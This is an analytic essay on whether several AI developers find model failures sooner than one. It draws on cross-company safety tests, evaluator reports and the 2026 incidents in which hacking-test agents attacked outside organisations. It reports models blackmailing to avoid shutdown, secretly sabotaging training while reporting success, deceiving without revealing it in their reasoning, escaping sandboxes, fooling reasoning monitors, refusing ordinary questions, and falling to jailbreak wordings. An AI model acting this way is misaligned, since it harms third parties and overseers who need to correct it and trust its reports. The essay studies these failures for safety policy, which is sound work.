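Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, suggests three reasons why different developers' models are similar: the developers train on much the same public text, reward similar answers when they train models on human feedback, and use similar architectures. He reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. He calculates each error by subtracting the actual outcome from the forecast, so all three errors on a question include the same outcome, which automatically raises the correlation. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they had different reasons for their answers.

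Developers also train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation, which can copy mistakes along with skills. *Three Ceilings* (2026) reports an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traced hidden links between model families to distillation, shared training text and alignment methods. In the HELM data, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Counting companies can therefore overstate the number of independent developers.

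Developers can also share blind spots because they test for similar things. Those that compete on the same public benchmarks have reason to look for the failures those benchmarks measure, and may neglect others. They can hire the same evaluation contractor, as Anthropic and Meta did. Staff who move between companies bring their ideas about what to test, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. These links are harder to measure than shared wrong answers because developers publish little about their internal tests.

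When developers use AI models to grade their tests, similarities between the models make the tests more alike too. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers, and each judge gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Kim and colleagues explain that a judge will mark a wrong answer correct if it would give the same answer itself. If several developers' models wrongly classify the same content as harmless, using them to grade each other's safety tests won't reveal the error.

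### How many searchers five developers amount to

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlation into an effective number of independent searchers:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the actual number and r is the average correlation between their errors. If r is 0, five searchers count as five. If r is 1, they count as one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent voters. Groups of five counted as 1.96 on average. At a correlation of 0.391, adding more models could never raise the effective number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

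The more correlated models' errors are, the fewer independent models they count as. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.591 between the errors of different small models estimating unknown quantities. At that correlation, five models count as about 1.5 independent models. If the errors of five developers' models were all correlated at 0.12, as those of the Claude and Gemini models were, the five would count as 3.4.

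The formula suits averaging and voting better than detection, which needs only one searcher to succeed. Kohli's data allow a more direct estimate. The nine models were each wrong on about 32% of items, and all nine were wrong together on 5.1%. It would take only 2.6 independent models with the same error rate to reduce joint failures to 5.1%, which is close to the formula's 2.18. However, Kohli deliberately included many items on which human annotators disagreed, and these may have produced extra shared errors.

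Five similar developers roughly count as two searchers. If each makes as much effort as a single developer would, together they find a common failure about twice as fast. If they divide one developer's effort among them, the advantage probably disappears, because with the diminishing returns assumed earlier (a = 0.5), they would have to count as more than 2.24 searchers to find the failure sooner. The estimate uses correlation between models' answers as a stand-in for correlation between companies' searches. Human testers at different companies may differ more than the models do, which would raise the estimate.

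One developer's models are likely to be more alike still. Nogueira and colleagues took majority votes among five programs and compared the gain in reliability with what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. Programs from a mix of models achieved 44% of that gain, and programs from a single model achieved 24%. A monopolist could narrow this gap by deliberately building varied models. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) shows that one decision-maker who combines several different algorithms can do at least as well as separate decision-makers who use one each. But the monopolist would have to pay for several lines of models, whereas rival developers produce some variety without planning it.

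## Developers and outside evaluators testing rival models

Premise 2 of the case for having several developers is that they test each other's models. This testing matters most when only one company's model has a failure. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement in 2025, and Anthropic has also tested rivals' models on its own initiative.

### The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through the public interface that paying customers use (OpenAI, 2025). Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Both published their results on 27 August.

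The Claude models' results on OpenAI's tests were mixed. In one test, OpenAI hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to extract it, and the Claude models and o3 all scored perfectly. On tests of factual accuracy without web access, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. They made few false statements as a result, but OpenAI thought the refusals made them less useful.

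OpenAI also tried jailbreaks, which are wordings that get a model to comply with a request it should refuse. It asked each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations. The Claude models resisted most of these but were weakest against questions in the past tense. Both models explained which tactics for promoting racism had worked in the past, a question that o3 and o4-mini refused to answer.

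OpenAI tested for scheming, the deceptive pursuit of a goal, by running 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. In one task, OpenAI gave the model an impossible programming problem and checked whether it falsely claimed success. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models schemed about equally often. In its written reasoning, however, OpenAI's o3 usually said it would lie before doing so, while Anthropic's Opus 4 often deceived without using any language associated with lying. A developer that monitors reasoning for stated plans to deceive would catch o3 more easily.

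Anthropic's most serious finding was that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to help simulated users with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks, according to a summary of its report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. These three models often needed little more than a direct request. o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures, but it refused inappropriately in about 4% of extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Every model, including Anthropic's own, would attempt blackmail to stay in operation when given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive.

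OpenAI did not name any dangerous failure that it first learned about from Anthropic. It wrote that Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on, and that its own tests had already shown that its reasoning models were more robust. It described some unusual scenarios, such as ones about whistleblowing, as new, and found the results reassuring. Anthropic was more surprised, calling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 "more permissive than we would expect", as heise online reported in *Jailbreak or drug lab?* OpenAI's account isn't conclusive, because a company has reasons not to admit that a competitor found a danger it had missed. Still, the exercise produced no confirmed case of a rival finding a dangerous failure before the model's owner did.

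The results were also slow to reach anyone else. OpenAI released GPT-5 in early August, before the results came out, so the public read about weaknesses in models that OpenAI had begun to replace.

Some of OpenAI's tests were better suited to finding weaknesses in its own models than in Anthropic's. In one, testers took prompts they had found by attacking OpenAI's models and replayed them on Claude, which can miss weaknesses that only Claude has. In another test, OpenAI told models to act as maths tutors and not give away answers. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to outside authority, such as a supposed message from a programme director, but was more likely to accept a claim that the rules had changed during the conversation. o3 had the opposite weakness. Testers who collected only the prompts that worked on o3 would therefore have missed much of what worked on Sonnet 4. Anthropic partly avoided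 this problem by having an AI agent run 50 open-ended investigations of each model, in conversations of about 100 turns.

Both companies also had trouble with grading. After reading many of the apparent jailbreaks, OpenAI concluded that most of the gap between Claude and its own reasoning models came from an automatic grader that often marked Claude's more nuanced refusals as failures. Anthropic relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score results. That may have favoured Claude, since Goel and colleagues found that AI judges give higher scores to models that make mistakes like their own.

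OpenAI and Anthropic nearly agreed to a second round of testing each other's models in 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement. Under the proposed terms, summarized by the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 in *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would have had access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and neither would have kept the other's data. The deal fell through after reaching the contract stage, according to Ehsan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

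### Testing rivals without their agreement

A developer can also buy access to a rival's model and test it without asking. Anthropic did this in *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study of 16 models from several developers. In some simulated scenarios, models from across the industry, including Claude, blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic published the findings, so every rival could read about the failure. It has since reported substantial progress in reducing this behaviour in Claude.

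*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) continued this work with newer models from six developers. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. In one scenario, an agent works for an AI company that is about to train a model in a way the agent has objected to. The agent can comply, refuse, block the training openly or tamper with it secretly. In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the training program a file of zeros instead of the data it needed. The training appeared to succeed but did not make the intended change, and Gemini reported a routine success. It admitted what it had done only when the simulated project leader asked direct questions.

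Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times on each of twelve models. The table gives the results for five of them, each from a different developer.

| Model | Runs with secret interference | Runs with open interference |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 7 |

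Open interference was common across the models, so any of these companies could have found it by testing its own. Secret interference occurred almost only in Gemini 3.1 Pro, and cross-firm testing matters most for failures like this. The result doesn't prove that outsiders found it first, since Google may have already seen it in private.

The study also does not show that the other models are safe. Lynch and colleagues developed the scenario largely by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and other models may fail in scenarios that nobody has tried. Twenty runs are too few to rule out rare behaviour. By the method the study uses for its error bars, zero cases in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. Gemini also wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that the situation might be a test, so it could behave differently in real use.

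Testing of this kind doesn't require a rival developer. Lynch and colleagues used Petri, an open-source automated auditor, so a university could test a monopolist's model in much the same way. But the university would have fewer models to compare. Eleven cases of secret sabotage look more alarming, and more fixable, when ten other models produced none in 200 runs.

### What rivals cannot test

Rivals can test a model only after its release. Suppose a company uses a new model internally for 90 days before selling it, and the model sabotages research from the first day. A rival can't detect this before day 90, however good its tests are. Even after release, the rival can't see how the company trained the model or what permissions the company gives its own agents, so it can't judge how much harm the sabotage could do inside the company.

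A rival's access also depends on the owner's terms of service. Soon after the 2025 tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude for breaking those terms. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the decision was unrelated to the tests.

Competitors gain from making each other's models look bad, so they have a reason to search hard for failures, but also to choose unfair scenarios. The tested company therefore has a reason to refuse cooperation. Lynch and colleagues reduce the suspicion of unfairness by publishing Claude's failures alongside those of other companies' models. One failed agreement in 2026 can't establish Ehsan's view that no voluntary safety agreement can escape the same trap, especially when the same two companies had completed an exercise the year before.

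### Evaluators with access to several companies

Third-party evaluators don't sell competing models, so companies can show them more than they can show rivals. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the evaluator study the risks from AI agents they use internally. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March.

METR tested the most capable internal models at all four companies and received nonpublic information about how the companies used them, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It could also read the models' chains of thought and see evidence about how the companies control their agents, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. As part of the work, a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, where his task was to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a "rogue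 deployment" without getting caught, as 80,000 Hours recounts in *Landmark new METR report*.

METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge. This is a warning about weak safeguards, and METR did not conclude that such a deployment had happened. A rival with only public access could not have reached METR's conclusion about the agents, because doing so required information about unreleased models and how companies monitor them.

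METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say in which nonpublic evidence it could publish. The public report came out at least six weeks after the assessment ended, so a company could learn of its own weaknesses well before its rivals did. METR states that, except where noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. That makes it less likely that the companies hid a major finding, but a redacted detail that doesn't affect METR's conclusions could still help a rival find the same weakness.

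In autumn 2026, two of the companies gave evaluators a longer-term presence. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six METR staff access like that of its employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

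In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Control over publication had already caused conflict. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) reports that both companies had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Rivals may need the same details that reveal how a model works in order to check their own models. In the earlier model of detection times, d counted only disclosures that others can use, so heavy redaction would lower d even if evaluators published every finding in some form.

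### Whether evaluators need several developers

An evaluator can do much of this work even if there is only one developer. METR (2026), for example, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risk of its models automating AI research. METR updated its review to anticipate changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. A monopolist could also invite an evaluator to criticize its risk reports.

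Evaluators might even study a monopolist more thoroughly. METR's staff had four weeks to assess four companies. With only one company to assess, they could have spent four times as long on it.

An evaluator that works with several developers and finds a gap in one company's monitoring also knows to look for that gap at the others, even if a confidentiality agreement prevents it from naming the first company. Other developers can therefore learn of a failure before anyone publishes it, provided the agreement allows the evaluator to reuse what it has learned.

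Outside evaluators can also get access more easily when there are several developers. A company that refuses to admit them stands out if three competitors have agreed. An evaluator that falls out with one company can continue at the others, whereas a monopolist could shut it out entirely. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have also given it model access and tokens (the units in which model use is metered) for its research. If all of this came from one company, METR would find it harder to risk a dispute with it.

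The advantage of having several developers is largest where access is voluntary. If the law required a monopolist to admit evaluators and let them publish, evaluators would no longer depend on competition between developers for access, though they would lose the chance to compare companies.

### Two laboratories under one owner

The US nuclear weapons programme has long had separate teams under one owner that check each other's work. The Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories both design the nuclear explosive part of American weapons, and the federal government owns both. The United States stopped explosive tests in 1992, so neither laboratory can check a weapon by detonating it. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) presents an expert committee's findings on how the laboratories review weapons without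 these tests.

Los Alamos and Livermore each take part in about 800 reviews a year, and about half of these include people from outside the laboratory. The two laboratories use different computer codes and different models of the physics. Both tend to trust a result when their simulations agree. When the simulations disagree, looking for the reason improves their understanding. For example, they had long disagreed about some properties of plutonium, but resolved some of these differences by comparing how well each approach fitted the data. This made their weapon simulations less uncertain.

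Since 2008, the director of each laboratory has been able to ask a team at the other laboratory for an independent assessment of a weapon. The team uses its own models and reports directly to that director. No funding decision depends on the outcome, and current and former directors told the committee that the process works partly because nobody wins or loses.

A review during a design competition had worse effects. Teams from the two laboratories proposed rival designs for a replacement warhead, and each criticised the other's design in a large meeting with government officials. The criticism substantively improved both designs, but it also left resentment between the laboratories and mistrust of the agency that ran the competition, which persisted in 2015.

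When AI companies test each other's models, their situation is more like that competition, because published criticism can drive away the other company's customers. METR's private reports to each company are closer to the directors' assessments, where the person responsible hears the criticism first and has less reason to resist it.

A third laboratory, Sandia, designs the non-nuclear parts of the weapons and has no American counterpart with the same range of expertise. The committee found that Sandia's component reviews only occasionally involved outside technical experts. In one case, Sandia's staff missed a mathematical error in a safety system despite several in-house reviews, and a reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it. Premise 2 predicts that outsiders will find safety problems that the owner has missed, as happened here.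 The OpenAI and Anthropic exercise did not confirm that prediction.

Internal reviews also caught significant problems at all three laboratories. The committee concluded that strong peer review and design competition increase confidence in the weapons. Its evidence was mostly examples that the laboratories chose to present, so it can't show how much sooner outsiders find errors.

The laboratories show that two teams can find each other's errors without belonging to separate companies. A common owner also removes some obstacles to sharing, since neither laboratory has to protect its profits from the other. However, the owner must keep the teams different. Some observers worried that the laboratories might lose their independence, because staff moved between them and the government encouraged them to share codes. A single AI developer would face similar pressure to merge teams whose work seemed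 to overlap, and if it merged them, no rival would preserve the variety.

### Leniency among competing evaluators

Having more evaluators doesn't always make testing stricter. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 testing stations. Stations with more competitors nearby passed more of the cars they tested and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, so a strict station risks losing them to a more lenient one.

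An AI developer that chooses its own evaluators could put similar pressure on them. This danger exists however many developers there are, because it comes from competition among evaluators. It may be worse with a single developer, since an evaluator that loses that client has no other developer to work for.

Unlike a driver, who bears little of the harm from a polluting car, an AI company suffers from some of its models' failures, so it has reason to want to know about them but less reason to want the public to know. Evaluators under pressure might therefore be frank with the company and lenient in what they publish, which would slow industry-wide detection more than first detection. They could also accept a narrower scope or choose milder wording, which outsiders would find harder to notice than a false pass on an emissions test.

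*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports many questions about evaluators' independence and the state of their science. But depending on companies for access did not stop METR from publicly reporting a conclusion about rogue deployments that was unwelcome to them. Evaluators would face less pressure to avoid such criticism if someone other than the developers assigned them. Letting an industry body choose the evaluators would reduce that pressure by less, even if the body were independent of any single company. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are already planning a safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

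## The evaluation breaches of July and August 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI models that developers and evaluators were testing for hacking skill reached systems outside the tests and broke into some of them. The first cases became public within three weeks of each other, and most of the organisations involved published dates that show who noticed what when. These cases are the most direct evidence from the AI industry on whether one developer's discovery helps others find their own failures sooner.

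### How each organisation found out

OpenAI's agents compromised parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face noticed first. It uses language models to sort its security alerts, and a combination of alerts exposed the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not whose model they ran on.

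OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged agents acting against OpenAI's own systems, but nobody yet saw a connection to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on 20 July and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Each company had needed the other's evidence to make the link. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

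OpenAI had missed earlier signs. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a hacking evaluation but advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They took the service offline, and OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations two days later.

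The public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It began on 23 July, and Anthropic halted all its hacking evaluations that day after seeing suspicious transcripts. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July. It initially reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July.

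The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident while testing seven models on hacking challenges. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI reported the incident on 4 August and said it had found no resulting harm.

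On the same day, OpenAI (2026) announced that two outside testing partners, AISI and Irregular, had found incidents involving its models. Irregular tests models' hacking skills for several developers.

Meta's case became public when the news site The Information reported that a Meta model had exploited a security flaw during a test. Meta confirmed the report. A letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates Meta's disclosure to 5 August. Meta was still investigating on 6 August, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

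| Whose models | First known breach or action | Detection lag | Who noticed first | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, at Hugging Face | 11 July | At most 5 days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face, the victim | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Anthropic's, three incidents | April | About 3 months for the earliest | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 30 July |
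| Anthropic's, a fourth incident | January | About 7 months | Anthropic, while preparing files for METR | September |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's, in AISI's tests | 25 July | 3 days | AISI | 4 August |
| Meta's | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 5–6 August |

OpenAI took nine days after the breach of Hugging Face to understand that its agents were responsible. If the failure is defined as agents leaving their tests without permission, someone at OpenAI had seen it by late May, about eight weeks before the company reacted. The simple model of detection times treats each developer as a single searcher that either knows about a failure or doesn't. But at OpenAI, some staff knew that the agents were sending each other messages, while the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize that this mattered.

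The two organisations whose monitoring happened to catch the activity had the shortest lags, and neither needed prompting from a rival. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the developers took and by the lack of real-time monitoring. Even AISI relied on general network monitoring, and it has since begun to introduce real-time monitoring of evaluations.

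### What OpenAI's disclosure changed

The earliest incident Anthropic found in July had gone unnoticed for about three months, and the search that uncovered it took about a day. This is the strongest evidence in the episode that several developers can detect failures faster than one. Anthropic already had all the transcripts. After OpenAI's disclosure, it had a reason to search them and knew to look for signs that a model had reached the internet from a test that should have been sealed off.

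Knowing what to look for made a large difference, because the three incidents came from only six of the 141,006 runs. Someone reading runs at random would have needed to read about 15,000 for an even chance of seeing one of the six.

Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July had not prompted the same search. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. A victim can report that agents attacked it, but usually only the organisation running a test can reveal that the attack came from that test. Other organisations then have a reason to check their own tests.

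Anthropic also took ideas for new tests from the disclosure, and has since built evaluations that recreate parts of its own incidents and of those at other companies, including a scenario based on the Hugging Face breach. This illustrates premise 3, since one developer's failure became something another could test for.

The time saved by the disclosure is harder to estimate. Suppose Anthropic's routine checks would eventually have found the April incident by chance, at a constant rate. If the average wait were one month, the checks would have only a 5% chance of finding nothing for three months, so the average wait was probably longer than a month. On this reasoning, the disclosure saved at least a month.

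But Anthropic would soon have had another reason to search. On 28 July AISI caught Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, acting against outsiders. Even if OpenAI had said nothing, Anthropic would presumably have heard about this within days and checked its own logs. OpenAI's disclosure may therefore have sped up the search by only a week or so. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so its incident would have given Anthropic less direct reason to check tests that were supposed to be sealed. It would still have been a strong hint, and a government evaluator could have given the same hint to a monopolist.

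OpenAI's disclosure did not prevent AISI's incident, which began four days later. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable. Anthropic found its three incidents on 24 July, the day before AISI's agents began to misbehave, but did not disclose them until two days after AISI stopped the runs. An earlier public warning might have made AISI pause.

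Anthropic's quick search was also incomplete. Anthropic used AI agents to search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly, but the agents missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR, which was to investigate the incidents independently. The runs included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had the longest known lag of all.

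Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in July. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

### Whether Anthropic's incidents were different in kind

Anthropic argued in July that its incidents were quite different from OpenAI's. It had discovered them through its own review. Its models had reached the internet through a path that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's had broken out of isolation. Anthropic's models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, so the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends). Its newest model had also stopped once it realised its target was real.

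Anthropic's follow-up in September undermined the last two points. Its researchers reran parts of the incident involving Mythos 5 with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model still took harmful actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When they reran the newest model from various points in its transcript, it continued the attack in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been lucky. Anthropic now describes two forms of misalignment in the incidents: its models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they pursued their tasks recklessly.

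The review did find incidents that no victim had reported, but it was a response to OpenAI's disclosure. The difference in how the models got out is more substantial. OpenAI's agents also worked together, while each Claude model acted alone, and Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to hide what they did. Models from both companies therefore pursued the goal of a test at the expense of outsiders, but they got the opportunity in different ways.

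Anthropic found its incidents despite these differences. A rival's disclosure can therefore help even when the failures don't match, as long as it shows other developers which records to check. This slightly widens the case for plurality, which otherwise depends on several models sharing the same failures.

The differences matter more when developers copy each other's remedies. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. Anthropic tried new monitors of this general kind on its own incidents, and they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model's reasoning led the monitor, like the model, to treat the environment as simulated. Anthropic's separate monitors for blocking actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour. A developer that adopted only OpenAI's monitoring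 of reasoning could still have missed an incident like the one involving Mythos 5.

### One contractor, several developers

Several of the incidents were not independent, because they involved the same third-party tester, Irregular. Irregular had built the test environments in all four of Anthropic's cases. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that it had also run the tests in which models from Meta and OpenAI compromised outside organisations. The breach of Hugging Face and AISI's incident happened in other environments.

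According to Anthropic, neither it nor Irregular knew that the tests had internet access until the July search. The fourth incident shows that tests already had access in January. The Gemini hacks that Google announced in September also took place in an Irregular test, in May. At least two developers and their contractor therefore had months when any of them might have noticed the problem.

*Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites a source who said the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards, which left each side unclear about how the tests would run. In looking for this fault, the developers were more like one searcher than several, because they all relied on the same contractor to keep the tests sealed.

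The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that Anthropic's cases were a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than four independent model failures. The supply-chain problem explains how the models got internet access, but they then behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and continued, while Gemini, according to Google, stopped each time it realised this. A contractor's mistake can therefore expose several separate failures.

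Sharing a contractor also seems to have helped the news spread. Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July, and Irregular told Sabin that in late July it had notified all the relevant developers. Willison (2026), in *20 posts tagged "accidental-cyberattacks"*, also writes that Google knew of its incidents in July. If these accounts are right, the developers Irregular worked for heard about the fault within days of Anthropic's discovery, without waiting for a rival to publish, and the whole industry had detected it by about the end of July, roughly seven weeks before the public learned of Google's case.

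Irregular could also make one repair for all its clients. According to Semafor, it has cut off internet access for every model it tests until it has a new way to contain them. If the developers had used separate contractors, the fault might have affected fewer of them, but each contractor with a similar fault would have had to find and repair it. A monopolist could face the same choice between one contractor and several.

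### What a single developer might have done

If a single company had built all of these highly capable models, it would have been the immediate suspect when Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. The attack might then have been linked to its model in less than the four days OpenAI took.

But suspicion alone would not have identified the cause. Hugging Face thought that an attacker might have used a jailbroken commercial model, and a monopolist could have assumed the same and looked for a criminal customer instead of checking its own tests. OpenAI had better clues, because its staff had already seen agents leave their tests and take over an internal service. Yet when Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI asked only about its own data.

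Once the company had made the link, it could probably have searched its logs as quickly as Anthropic did. It would have had more transcripts to search, but Anthropic's later scan shows that one company can search hundreds of millions. It also would not have had to wait for a rival's announcement. It is doubtful, though, whether it would have looked beyond the team whose test had gone wrong. Anthropic's incidents would have been in another team's records, and that team might have used a different contractor and considered its own tests safe.

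OpenAI's behaviour after the breach gives some indication of what a monopolist would have done. In a 28 July update to its original announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had also used exposed credentials on a few other services, some of them in other evaluations. So a developer can widen a search to its other tests without a rival's example, and OpenAI had results about a week after making the link. But Willison records that in September outside researchers found further activity by OpenAI's agents, some of it dating from May. OpenAI may have missed this activity or left it out. Anthropic's search was faster but also missed an incident, so neither company's record shows clearly what a monopolist would have achieved.

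Hugging Face did benefit from having a choice of developers. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which it did not name, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they did not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It switched to GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. With that model, Hugging Face examined more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, when it would normally have expected to need days.

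The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) credits GLM-5.2 with helping to detect and respond to the breach, but Hugging Face says its monitoring had already raised the alarm before GLM-5.2 helped with the analysis. Faster analysis still aided detection more broadly, because Hugging Face's findings helped OpenAI recognise its own agents. If the industry had only one developer, and that developer's safeguards blocked such analysis, Hugging Face would have had to do it by hand or with weaker tools.

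A monopolist could avoid this by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model or by letting them download one. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users after the breach. Because there was another developer, Hugging Face didn't have to wait for such permission during the attack.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said in OpenAI's announcement that safety "won't be solved by any single company working in secret". The episode is stronger evidence for his point about secrecy than for his point about the number of companies. OpenAI made the link because Hugging Face shared what it had found, and Hugging Face was a victim, not a competitor with a similar model.

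### How far one episode can go

We can't know how quickly these breaches would have been found in an industry with one developer, and the events came too close together to separate their effects. Within eight days, OpenAI disclosed its breach, Anthropic searched its logs and warned Irregular, and AISI's monitoring raised an alarm. Any of these could have led someone to the remaining incidents. Anthropic is the only company known to have started a search because a rival disclosed a failure. Google may have learned of its incidents from Irregular, and it is unclear how Meta learned of its own.

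The known lags are also a biased sample, because they cover only incidents that somebody found and made public. Anthropic's July figures looked complete until the fourth incident more than doubled the company's longest lag. Undiscovered incidents would raise the true average further, and we cannot tell whether a plural industry has more of them than a concentrated one would.

The developers' disclosures do not settle the question either. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts, while Meta and Google confirmed their cases after journalists had learned of them. Two out of four gives an estimate of 0.5 for *d*, the probability that a developer publishes what it finds. In the simple model with a = 0.5, that is exactly the break-even value for four developers, so a different decision by any one of these companies would have moved the estimate above or below it.

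## Evidence from software vulnerability disclosure

The breaches of 2026 were one episode at a few organisations. Software security has a much longer record, because vendors (the companies and projects that make software) have been repairing flaws for decades and researchers have dated many of the repairs. A vulnerability, which is a weakness that lets an attacker abuse a program, resembles a gap in an AI model's safeguards. Several vendors' products can contain the same vulnerability.

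### How a flaw becomes public

Someone who finds a flaw can exploit it, sell it, keep quiet or tell the vendor. Once informed, the vendor writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and users then install it. Attackers can exploit the flaw at several points in this process. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* describes a life cycle in which private exploitation, by the finder and a small circle, may be followed by public exploitation once someone publishes a description of the flaw.

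If someone who finds a vulnerability tells only the vendor, the vendor can put off fixing it, but publishing the details at once gives attackers a head start. A disclosure deadline is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor privately and sets a date for publishing the details.

The best-known deadline comes from Project Zero, a Google team that searches for flaws in widely used software, most of it from other companies. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the team publishes each flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, even if there is no patch. If attackers are already using the flaw, the limit is 7 days. The team has made five exceptions in 12 years.

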